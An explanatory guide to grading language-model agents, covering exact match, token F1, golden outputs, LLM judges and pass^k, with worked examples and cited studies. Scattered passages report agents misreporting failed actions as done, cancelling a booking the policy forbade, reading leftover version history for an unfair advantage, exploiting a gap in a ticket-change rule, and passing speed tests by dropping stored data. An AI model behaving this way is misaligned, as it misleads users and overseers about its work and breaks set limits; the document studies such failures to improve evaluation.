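# Grading language-model agents with exact match, golden outputs and expert review: what each method gets wrong and how to combine them

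## What is graded in an agent run, and how a grade can be wrong

A language-model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps, for example to search a flight database, edit files or issue a refund. Developers evaluate agents by giving them test cases and deciding whether each attempt succeeded. That decision is trivial on a multiple-choice exam, but it can be the hardest part of evaluating an agent, because the agent leaves behind a message, a changed database and a long log of actions, which may be inconsistent with one another. Evaluators commonly match the agent's answer against a known answer as text, compare the run with a reference output, or ask experts to review a sample of runs. All three methods produce some wrong grades, but the kinds of errors differ.

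A *task* is one test case with defined inputs and a criterion for success. For example, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent for a seat on Tuesday's morning flight to Denver, charged to the card on file. Each attempt at the task is a *run*, and evaluators usually make several because a model's output varies between attempts. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and results. The *end state* is the state of the environment when the run stops, which in this example is the contents of the reservation database. The *grader* is whatever assigns the verdict. These definitions follow Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which uses "trial" for run and "outcome" for end state. The guide also uses the flight example to show that the grade should depend on whether a reservation exists, even if the agent tells the customer that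 the flight is booked.

Agents that fail a task often claim to have completed it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's own check marked 1,730 runs as failures, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent claimed in its closing message that the action had gone through. A grader that relied on the closing message would have passed all 616. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check the state. Advani classified the messages using text patterns, which agreed with a hand check of 200 runs 91.5% of the time, so the counts are approximate.

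### The answer, the end state and the path

The closing message is one of three things a grader can examine. For some tasks, such as telling a user what a company earned last quarter, it is the only one that matters.

For the booking, the end state matters more, and a careful check also confirms that nothing changed that shouldn't have. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business workflows whose checks reject missing, wrong and extra effects. Checks like these would fail an agent that booked the right seat but also cancelled the customer's flight home.

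The path is the sequence of steps in the transcript. Anthropic's engineers advise against the common temptation to require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody foresaw. Their general rule is to grade what the agent produced, but some violations don't change the end state. In *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the final database with an annotated goal and concede that passing this check may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent might return an order without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids. The final database would be the same as if the agent had asked, so a grader would need the transcript to detect the violation.

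### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic's engineers sort graders into three kinds and list what each does well and badly.

| Grader | Typical checks | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | String matches, software tests, database queries, checks on tool calls | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid variations its author did not expect; little nuance; limited on subjective tasks |
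| LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade) | Scoring against a rubric, comparison with a reference, votes among several judges | Flexible, scalable, copes with open-ended tasks and free-form output | Verdicts can change on repetition; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
| Person | Expert review, crowdsourced judgement, spot checks | Matches the judgement of expert users; serves to calibrate LLM judges | Expensive, slow, experts often hard to find in numbers |

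Practitioners recommend grading with code where it works, using a model judge where the task needs flexibility, and using people sparingly, to check the other graders. If a task has several graders, the designer must choose whether to require a pass from every one or set a threshold for their weighted total. All of this is advice rather than measured results.

Golden outputs are missing from the table because a golden output is only the reference against which the agent's result is compared. The reference may be an answer, an end state, a list of actions or a set of hidden tests. For the booking, it could be a single database row with the passenger, flight, seat and card. A program can test whether the agent's row equals the golden row, or an LLM judge or a person can compare the two. These methods make different errors even with the same reference. Suppose the golden row holds a window seat,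 but the customer never mentioned seats. The program fails an agent that booked an aisle seat. An LLM judge may reasonably accept the aisle seat, but it may also accept a wrong date. A team that reports only that it graded "against golden outputs" has therefore left out how it made the comparison.

### False passes and false fails

Suppose the booking agent makes 100 runs, and someone has carefully inspected each one to determine its correct grade. The numbers are invented.

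| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Grader fails the run | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 8 runs in the top row that truly failed are false passes, and the 6 successes in the row below are false fails. Four rates follow:

- The false-pass rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader passes: 8/40, or 20%.
- The false-fail rate is the share of truly successful runs that the grader fails: 6/60, or 10%.
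- Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded: 54/62, or 87%.
- Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes: 54/60, or 90%. It always equals one minus the false-fail rate.

People often use the wrong denominator. Dividing the 8 false passes by all 62 passes gives 13%, which is one minus precision, not the false-pass rate.

The grader reports 62% success against a true 60%, which looks excellent for a grader that got 14 verdicts wrong. The errors happen to cancel. Keep the same grader, with the same two error rates, and give it a weaker and a stronger agent:

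| True success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Reported success | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 34% | 53% |
| 60% | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% | 87% |
| 90% | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% | 98% |

Precision runs from 53% to 98% although the grader is the same. A weak agent fails often, so wrongly passing a fifth of its failures produces almost as many false passes as genuine ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a case from their work at Meta in which a "positive" was a safety violation. The judge caught 76% of violations and cleared 85% of harmless responses, yet its precision was only 32% because violations made up just 8.3% of the 1,000 labelled examples. Precision therefore depends on both the grader and the agent, and a team should not assume that a figure measured on one agent holds for another.

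Collot and colleagues also write out the relation between the true and the reported rate. In the terms used here:

reported rate = (1 − false-fail rate) × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate)

For the invented grader, the measured success rate is 0.2 + 0.7 × true rate. Measured differences between agents are therefore 0.7 times the true differences, so the 30 points that separate the second and third agents appear as 21. The grader overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below two-thirds and understates it for any agent above that.

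The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay the same when the agent changes, but they may not. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied judges on 35 submissions to a coding benchmark and found that they accepted failed patches more often as the agents became more capable. Error rates carry over to a new agent better than precision does, but a team still has to check them on that agent.

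### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and valid if its verdict tracks what the evaluator meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to test because it can be checked without knowing the correct verdict, so it is tempting to offer it as evidence of the grader's quality.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), an LLM judge graded 2,160 runs on τ²-bench twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. But it agreed with the benchmark's comparison of end states on 56.2% of runs, where a coin flip would agree on 50%. In one run, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the run, but the database check fails it. The judge would doubtless pass the run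 again, because it bases its verdict on the conversation, which went well.

Grading by code can also be wrong, even when it is consistent. A database comparison returns the same verdict every time, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark needs both outcome validity, which means that a pass shows the agent completed the task, and task validity, which means that completing the task requires the ability being tested. The empty agent passes because these tasks lack task validity, a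 problem that a more careful database comparison would not catch.

Two common quality checks measure reliability, though teams may read them as measuring validity. The first is re-scoring a frozen set of labelled outputs from time to time. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the judge but cannot reveal that the judge misreads a new agent's outputs, since the frozen set contains none of them. The second is measuring agreement between graders, which evaluators often report as Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance). Reviewers with the same blind spot can agree on wrong grades.

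### What counts as success

So far we have used the two-by-two table as if it were clear whether each run succeeded. But "succeeded" can mean at least three things: the agent did the task, it followed the rules while doing so, or someone can use the result as it stands.

The first two often differ. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench and concluded that 27–78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, concealed a violation, such as a broken policy or a false statement to the customer. The upper end deserves some caution. An LLM judge, GPT-5, identified the violations and was also one of the three models tested. Cao, Driouich and Thomas read 131 cases by hand. Even the lower end would mean that more than a quarter of the passes were not what an airline would call a success.

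Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests would not have been merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted for noise in their judgments. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

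Sometimes the definitions of success conflict. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes τ²-bench runs in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy prohibits. The model cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight. The benchmark counted only a refusal as correct, so these runs failed. The engineering guide describes a run of this kind as a better solution for the user, whereas the system card treats the behaviour as exploiting a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The verdict was a false fail if success means getting the customer onto the right flight within the written rules, but not if it means respecting what the airline intended. Improving the grader can't settle this, so the designer has to choose a definition before anyone can fill in the columns of the table.

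### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

When an agent attempts the same task several times, its success can be reported as pass@k or pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard unbiased estimator for it. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task 75% of the time, then over three independent runs pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test several patches and keep the one that works, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt needs pass^k.

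Raising a success rate to the power k gives the chance that k runs all succeed only when the rate is for a single task. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50% per run on the 507 workflows of Li and colleagues, and 0.665 to the twentieth power is about 0.03%. Its measured pass^20 was much higher, at 47.53%, because the agent almost always completes some tasks and almost never completes others. The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs.

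Repeated runs are useful because an agent's score can vary from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran identical agents ten times each on a coding benchmark and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as many improvements that developers announce. But repetition does not average out the grader's mistakes. If an agent always books correctly, the invented grader's 10% false-fail rate lowers pass^3 from 100% to 0.9³, or 73%. If an agent never books correctly, the grader's 20% false-pass rate raises pass@3 from zero to 49%. These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent across runs. If the grader instead makes the same mistake on every run of a task, the two scores stay at 90% and 20%, and more runs will not reveal the error.

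## Scoring short answers by exact match and token overlap

Some tasks have a short answer that the evaluator knows in advance, such as a date, a name or a number. A program can grade these tasks by comparing the agent's answer with the golden one. The usual scores, exact match and token F1, became standard through SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2016. Every answer in SQuAD is a phrase copied from a Wikipedia passage that the model receives with the question, so a correct answer is usually worded like the golden one. An agent that searches the web and answers in its own words may be correct but use quite different wording.

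### From the agent's message to a score

The grader works through four steps.

1. Extract the final answer from the agent's last message. The easiest way is to tell the agent beforehand to put its answer in a marked field. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, read only the text between a pair of answer tags and give a run without an answer zero.
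2. Normalise both texts, so that differences of form don't count. The SQuAD script converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation, drops "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces.
3. Compare the result with every answer the evaluator accepts. One trivia question asks in which palace Henry VIII was born, and both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia" are right.
4. Keep the highest score. "Palace of Placentia" has a token F1 of 0.40 against the first name and 1 against the second, so the agent gets 1. Averaging the two would lower the agent's score merely because the evaluator had listed another name.

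Exact match is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to at least one normalised golden answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the agent's answer

recall = shared words / words in the golden answer

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in the agent's answer + words in the golden answer)

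Precision and recall here count words in a single answer, whereas a grader's precision and recall count runs. The last form of the equation is the easiest to work out by hand:

| Golden answer | Agent's answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.40, or 0.50 without "the" | Yes |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67 | No |
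| Flight was cancelled | Flight was not cancelled | 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86 | No |
| 56000 | 56,000 | 1 or 0, depending on the normaliser | Yes |

The Sweden example comes from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), and Wan and colleagues report the wrong date and the comma. Exact match rejects both wrong answers, but it also rejects the correct full sentence about Sweden. Token F1 scores that sentence below both wrong answers, so no pass mark could accept it and reject them.

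Length explains much of this. If the golden answer is one word and the agent gives it in a reply of n words, token F1 is 2/(n + 1), so a correct nine-word reply scores 0.20. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the prompt that asked for the answer moved a model's average F1 on one benchmark by 34 points.

Average F1 is also easy to misread as a success rate. An agent that got only the day wrong in every date would average 0.67 without giving a correct answer.

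### Errors of the metric and errors of the code

Some of these errors come from the implementation and can be fixed by changing a line of code. Only the others, which would remain even in a perfect implementation, are a reason to abandon the metric.

Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with the verdicts of an LLM judge on 1,176 answers and sorted the errors into patterns. They give examples of each pattern but not its frequency. Some wrong answers scored high, such as "June 16, 1909" against "June 16, 1911" and "Laurel McGraw Wagner" against "Lauren McGraw Wagner", which both got 0.67. Some correct answers scored zero, such as "Trojans" against "the Trojan side" and "Through advertisements" against "a commercial". Token F1 makes these errors because it counts identical words without accounting for which words matter or which mean the same. It also ignores word order, so "Chelsea beat Arsenal"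 would score a perfect 1 against "Arsenal beat Chelsea".

Wan and colleagues describe a normaliser that removes punctuation, which would turn "56,000" into "56000" and give a score of 1, but their table of errors gives 0.00. The most likely explanation is that the code replaces each punctuation mark with a space, which splits the number into "56" and "000". That would also explain why the agent scored 1.00 after confusing the even integers (2ℤ) with the integers modulo 2 (ℤ₂). In LaTeX's mathematical notation, the two expressions break into the same three pieces if the code replaces punctuation with spaces, but not if it deletes the punctuation.

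Deleting punctuation also creates errors. It turns "3.5 million" into "35 million" and "-5" into "5", so even exact match can pass a wrong answer. Dropping articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". SQuAD's rules suit phrases from an encyclopedia, but an evaluator whose golden answers are numbers should parse them as numbers.

Implementations also count repeated words differently, so two teams can report different token F1 scores for the same answers. The formula in Wan and colleagues uses sets, so each word counts once and "New York" scores 1 against "New York, New York". Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, count repetitions, so the same pair scores 0.67.

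In an example from Wu and colleagues, token overlap underrates a correct answer and overrates a wrong one. The golden answer is "7 May 2023". A correct reply in a full sentence scores 0.375, while the wrong answer "8 May 2023" scores 0.667. Shortened to "May 7, 2023", the correct reply still scores only 0.857. Counting the comma and the full stop as words reproduces these scores exactly. SQuAD's normaliser would raise the short reply to 1 and the full sentence to 0.46, which is still below the score for the wrong date.

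A few entries in the catalogue result from errors in the golden answer. One golden answer is "eddieredmayne", without a space, and another spells the wolf Akela as "akele". For a question about a number of states, the agent answered "4" but the golden answer is "D", apparently the letter of a multiple-choice option, so no change to the metric or the normaliser will fix the mismatch.

Wu and colleagues have a language model cut each long reply down to its essential content before scoring. The model sees the question and the reply but not the golden answer, which is sensible because it might otherwise edit the reply towards the right answer. Across six memory systems for agents, the shortening raised average F1 by 0.7 to 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. It also changed their order. MemoryOS scored higher than MemTree before the shortening and lower after it. Anyone who adds such a step should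 read a sample of its output, because a shortened answer can lose a "not" or a "probably".

### How text scores compare with human labels

Evaluators need human labels to measure how often a grader makes errors, because examples show only that errors exist. Researchers often skip this step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on methods for estimating how certain a language model is of its output. Testing such a method means checking whether it gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so researchers must first grade the answers. In 61 of the papers, they used an automated grader, and only 14 of those 61 papers validated it against human judgment. The survey did not cover agent evaluation, where the share of papers that validate their graders could be higher or lower.

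Ilia and Aziz then ran the missing comparison on 300 short factual questions from two benchmarks. They collected answers from four small open models and had a person label all 1,200. A second annotator labelled two sets of 100. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones, so the labels are less certain for the ambiguous questions.

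The authors rate each grader by the F1 of its verdicts, which combines their precision and recall. This is separate from token F1, which measures the words an answer shares with the golden answer. For trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, they put exact match in the bad group, token F1 with a pass mark of 0.2 in the medium group, and two LLM judges that saw the golden answers in the good group. They also tested ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It was in the good group with a pass mark of 0.1 but in the medium group with a pass mark of 0.3. A simple overlap score could therefore reach the same group as the LLM judges, but only with the right pass mark, and the ranking of graders varied by dataset and model.

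The code behind the poor exact-match result only trimmed surrounding spaces and converted text to lower case, and Ilia and Aziz describe no step that extracts a final answer. A model that replied "Sweden." with a full stop would have failed. The result is a fair warning about using exact match on free-form replies, but it is little evidence of how exact match performs on a marked answer field with a proper normaliser.

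They also tested how grading errors affect conclusions by comparing seven confidence methods, using human labels to establish the true ranking. On the Llama-3.1-8B trivia answers, the truly best method ranked 2.3 on average under the good graders and 4.4 under the bad ones. Graders with nearly the same F1 also produced different rankings, because their errors fell on different answers. The same could happen when comparing agents. If one agent answers in sentences and another in single words, a text score will mark more of the first agent's correct answers wrong, and adding more questions won't remove this bias.

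### Setting a pass mark for token F1

Token F1 needs a pass mark to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The right pass mark depends on how long the answers are, so published values are a poor guide and it has to be set using labelled answers. For example, with a one-word golden answer, a pass mark of 0.5 fails every correct reply longer than three words.

In this invented example, a team labels 200 answers from its own agent, finds 120 correct and 80 wrong, and then tries three pass marks.

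| Pass mark | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 114 of 120 | 36 of 80 | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 96 of 120 | 20 of 80 | 20% | 25% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 66 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 45% | 5% | 35% |

The true success rate is 60%. A pass mark of 0.2 gives the fewest wrong verdicts (42, compared with 44 at 0.5 and 58 at 0.8), but it passes almost half of the wrong answers. A pass mark of 0.5 gives a success rate close to the true one, but only because its 24 false fails nearly cancel its 20 false passes. If a wrong answer would do real harm, 0.8 may be the best of the three, though token F1 is then so close to exact match that the team might as well use exact match.

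The team should choose the pass mark on one part of the labelled answers and measure the error rates on the rest, since the value that looks best on any sample does so partly by chance. It should also fix the pass mark before comparing agents, and label some answers from each new agent because they may be wordier than the last agent's. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 labelled answers per setting were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Estimating an error rate precisely requires more, and the 5% false-pass rate in the table rests on four answers.

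If no pass mark gives acceptable error rates, the team needs a different grader.

### The CORE-Bench correction

A strict comparison can also distort a published result. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. A researcher at Anthropic who examined the failures found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the benchmark corrected and different software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

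The change of software probably contributed more to the rise from 42% to 95% than the grading corrections did, though people sometimes attribute the rise to a bad grader. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor (2025) writes that Nicholas Carlini reported far better results for the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in CORE-Agent, the software Kapoor's team had used. The team, which runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton, spent three days checking the claim. The leaderboard lists the model at 42.22% with CORE-Agent, on the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and at 77.78% with Claude Code, on the page *Claude Code*. If the second figure predates the grading corrections, as its distance from 95% suggests, the new software accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the corrections for about 17. Nobody has reported how the corrections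 alone would have changed the original agent's score.

Seventeen points is still a large error. A numerical tolerance would have prevented the part caused by "96.12", since the two values differ by about 0.005%. But the tolerance has to suit the question. One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, asks for a baseball player's number of at-bats in a season, and the golden answer is 519. A tolerance of 1% would accept any whole number from 514 to 524, though only 519 is correct.

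The leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that the team fixed the grading errors by scoring manually. A team that does this should review some of the answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong. If it reviews only the answers marked wrong, the score can rise but not fall, because answers wrongly marked correct are never fixed.

### LLM judges that see the golden answer

The usual remedy for rigid text matching is to show an LLM judge the question, the golden answer and the agent's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. The judge can recognise that "Trojans" and "the Trojan side" mean the same thing and that 2 June and 3 June are different dates. This is much easier than grading without a reference, because the judge doesn't have to produce the correct answer itself.

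Two of the studies above drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Chen and colleagues grade all their question-answering benchmarks with an LLM judge because token F1 depends heavily on length. Wu and colleagues keep F1 and use the judge only as a complementary measure, because the judge makes mistakes too. The choice of metric can change a ranking. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the memory system MemOS beats Zep on F1, 48.9 to 46.6, but Zep scores slightly higher with the judge, 80.8% to 80.0%.

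Wu and colleagues illustrate the judge's weakness with a teacher who tells an assistant that Pluto is officially a dwarf planet but that the teacher's course still counts it as a planet. When asked how the course categorises Pluto, the assistant answers that it is a planet, which is also the golden answer. The judge marked this wrong because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet. It had the golden answer in its prompt but overrode it with general knowledge, which a string comparison cannot do.

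A judge's prompt can also make it too lenient. Wu and colleagues instruct their judge to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". The prompt's example is a shell necklace bought in Hawaii, but the instruction, read literally, would also accept a shell bracelet. Chen and colleagues report that lenient judge prompts can reverse the ranking of methods on questions about past conversations, so they use a strict judge. Reports of a judge's scores should therefore include the judge's prompt.

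The best-known reason to trust such judges is that different models mostly agree. Wan and colleagues had two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite, grade their 1,176 answers, and the verdicts matched on 1,148 (97.6%). They checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found that Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 (4 too lenient, 11 too strict) and Flash in 13 (all too strict).

This shows that the cheaper model is a good substitute for the more expensive one, which was Wan and colleagues' question, but not that either model is right 97.6% of the time. The disagreements show only that Flash made at least 13 errors, or 1.1%. If both models accepted the same wrong name, the answer is among the 1,148 agreements, which the check of disagreements did not cover. Models from one company may well make the same mistakes. Flash's false passes are a particular worry, because all 13 of the errors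 found were false fails, so Flash-Lite must also have passed any wrong answer that Flash passed.

Wan and colleagues have some direct evidence, because they inspected 100 randomly chosen verdicts and found "strong agreement" with their own judgment, though they give no figure. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the evidence for it would come from the 100 human checks, not the 1,176 comparisons between models.

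They also trained agents with an LLM judge's verdicts as the training signal, and these agents did substantially better than agents trained on token F1. Flash-Lite gave the training signal and Flash graded the results, so the agents might simply have learned to produce answers that Gemini models grade highly. Replacing Flash-Lite with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made no clear difference, which makes that explanation less likely, although Flash still did the final grading. These results all concern concrete questions with few valid answers, and Wan and colleagues caution that open-ended research questions are much harder to grade.

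A judge of this kind therefore needs to be tested against answers that people have labelled, just as an F1 pass mark does. The test should include near misses, such as a date one day off, an inserted "not" or a similar name, because a random sample may contain hardly any. The judge should be instructed to treat the golden answer as correct even if it looks wrong. Anthropic's engineers recommend letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. A person can then review those cases.

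### When exact match is still the best choice

Exact match is the best grader when the answer has one correct form or a short list of them, and the task tells the agent which form to use. It suits order numbers, multiple-choice letters, dates in a prescribed format and whole-number counts. Anthropic's engineers give a company's quarterly revenue as another example, but the task should still state the unit and the rounding, or "$4.2 billion" will fail to match "$4,200 million".

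Under these conditions exact match costs nothing, returns the same result every time and rarely passes a wrong answer. Most of its errors are correct answers marked wrong, so a team can find them by reading the failed answers. It can then add a missing alias or fix the normaliser, and regrade every agent. It can also send only the mismatches to an LLM judge, which saves money and prevents the judge from overruling an exact match, as in the Pluto case.

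### What the answer text leaves out

Every method so far looks only at the agent's answer, so two runs with the same answer get the same grade whatever else happened.

Exact-match scores hide guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so an agent that is 10% sure loses nothing by guessing. According to a post on the Princeton leaderboard's *Insights* page, OpenAI argues that language models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing. A partial fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. For this to be fair, the agent has to know the rule in advance. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately is simpler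 and loses no information. Neither approach can identify lucky guesses, and a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

Exact match and token overlap also miss side effects. An agent may correctly state the amount of a customer's refund after issuing the refund twice, and a grader would have to check the end state to catch the error.

Comparing answers also can't show how the agent reached its answer. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the version history left over from earlier attempts. An answer obtained that way can match the golden answer perfectly. Neither a string comparison nor an LLM judge that sees only the two answers can detect this, because the evidence is in the transcript.

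## Writing golden outputs and testing them before use

A golden output can be a short text, or it can specify the end state a run should reach, the actions the run must contain, or the tests the agent's work must pass. These other forms can catch errors that don't show in the agent's answer, such as a refund issued twice, but they take more effort to write and can be wrong in more ways. A mistake in one of them affects every run of the task by any agent.

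### Four forms of golden output

For an *answer*, the evaluator writes down the value, its accepted variants and the required format. Some benchmarks instead store a procedure for producing the answer. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries, and its golden outputs are queries. The grader runs both queries and compares the results, so the agent's query can pass even if it looks different from the golden one.

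An *end state* takes more work. For the Denver booking, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Save a copy of the reservation database as it stands before the run.
2. Make the correct booking by hand on a second copy, with the same tools the agent will have.
3. List the differences between the copies. There should be two: a new reservation for Tuesday's morning flight and one charge to the card on file.
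4. Mark the fields that may vary, such as the booking reference, the time of booking and, since the customer never mentioned it, the seat.
5. After each run, compare the agent's whole database with the golden one, ignoring only the marked fields. Then restore the original copy for the next run.

Four invented runs show why the comparison should cover the whole database:

| Run | Reservations | Charges | Verdict |
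|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuesday morning flight, aisle seat | One | Pass |
| B | Tuesday morning flight, window seat | Two | Fail |
| C | Tuesday morning flight, but the customer's flight home is gone | One | Fail |
| D | No change | None | Fail |

A grader that only looked up the new reservation would pass A, B and C. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop software. Both check only the parts of the environment that the task should change, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass.

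*Required actions* are a list of tool calls that the transcript must contain. Anthropic's engineers give a sample configuration for a refund task, in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. The grader searches the transcript for each call and checks its parameters. This form suits rules that an agent can break without changing the end state, such as a rule to verify identity. The list should contain only the calls that the task or the policy requires.

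Programming tasks usually use *hidden tests*. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains how the best-known coding benchmark uses them. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug fix in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's change and runs both the tests that failed because of the bug and a set of tests that passed before the change. All of them must now pass. The grader does not compare the agent's code with the original fix, called the gold patch, which serves only to show that a solution exists.

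### How golden outputs misgrade runs

A golden output can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that annotators rechecked about 500 of BIRD's golden queries and found 11.65% incorrect. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. It drops the others for reasons that include wrong passenger details in the answer key and keys that cancel flights the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

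Fixing the wrong golden queries and regrading is safer than correcting the score with a formula, because even the direction of the correction depends on an assumption. In a worked example, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the leading BIRD system, which scored 74.9%, has a true success rate between 66.8% and 71.4%. Their formula assumes that the system passes tasks with wrong golden queries as often as it passes the rest. But to pass such a task, the system would have to get the same wrong result as the annotator. If that never happens, all its passes come from the 88.35% of tasks with sound queries, and its success rate on those is 74.9/88.35, or about 85%.

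Another fault is listing only one valid solution when there are several. A BIRD question asks about "the country with the smallest population". If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the grader accepts only the golden query's result. A harder case is Claude Opus 4.5's workaround for the ban on changing basic economy tickets. τ²-bench marked it as a failure because the golden output allowed only a refusal. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model stopped doing this once the policy said it was intended to prevent every route to a change. Designers should add the workaround's end state to the accepted ones if they consider it legitimate, and otherwise close the gap in the policy text so that the golden output doesn't enforce a rule the agent never received.

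Golden outputs can also require details that the task never stated. METR found that several of its tasks asked agents to reach a given score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic's engineers point out that this penalised models that followed the instruction, including Claude, and rewarded models that ignored it. The error therefore distorted the comparison between models as well as their scores. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked for it in one particular place.

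The fourth fault is a golden output that an agent can match by doing nothing, as the empty agent did on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Pass^k is meant to reward reliability, but it makes this fault worse. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. The pass^k of an agent that attempts the tasks falls as k rises, so the measure ends up favouring the agent that does nothing. The evaluator can repair such a task by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable.

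Finally, an agent can do substantial work and match the golden output without completing the task. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated the pattern and recalculated each value as needed.

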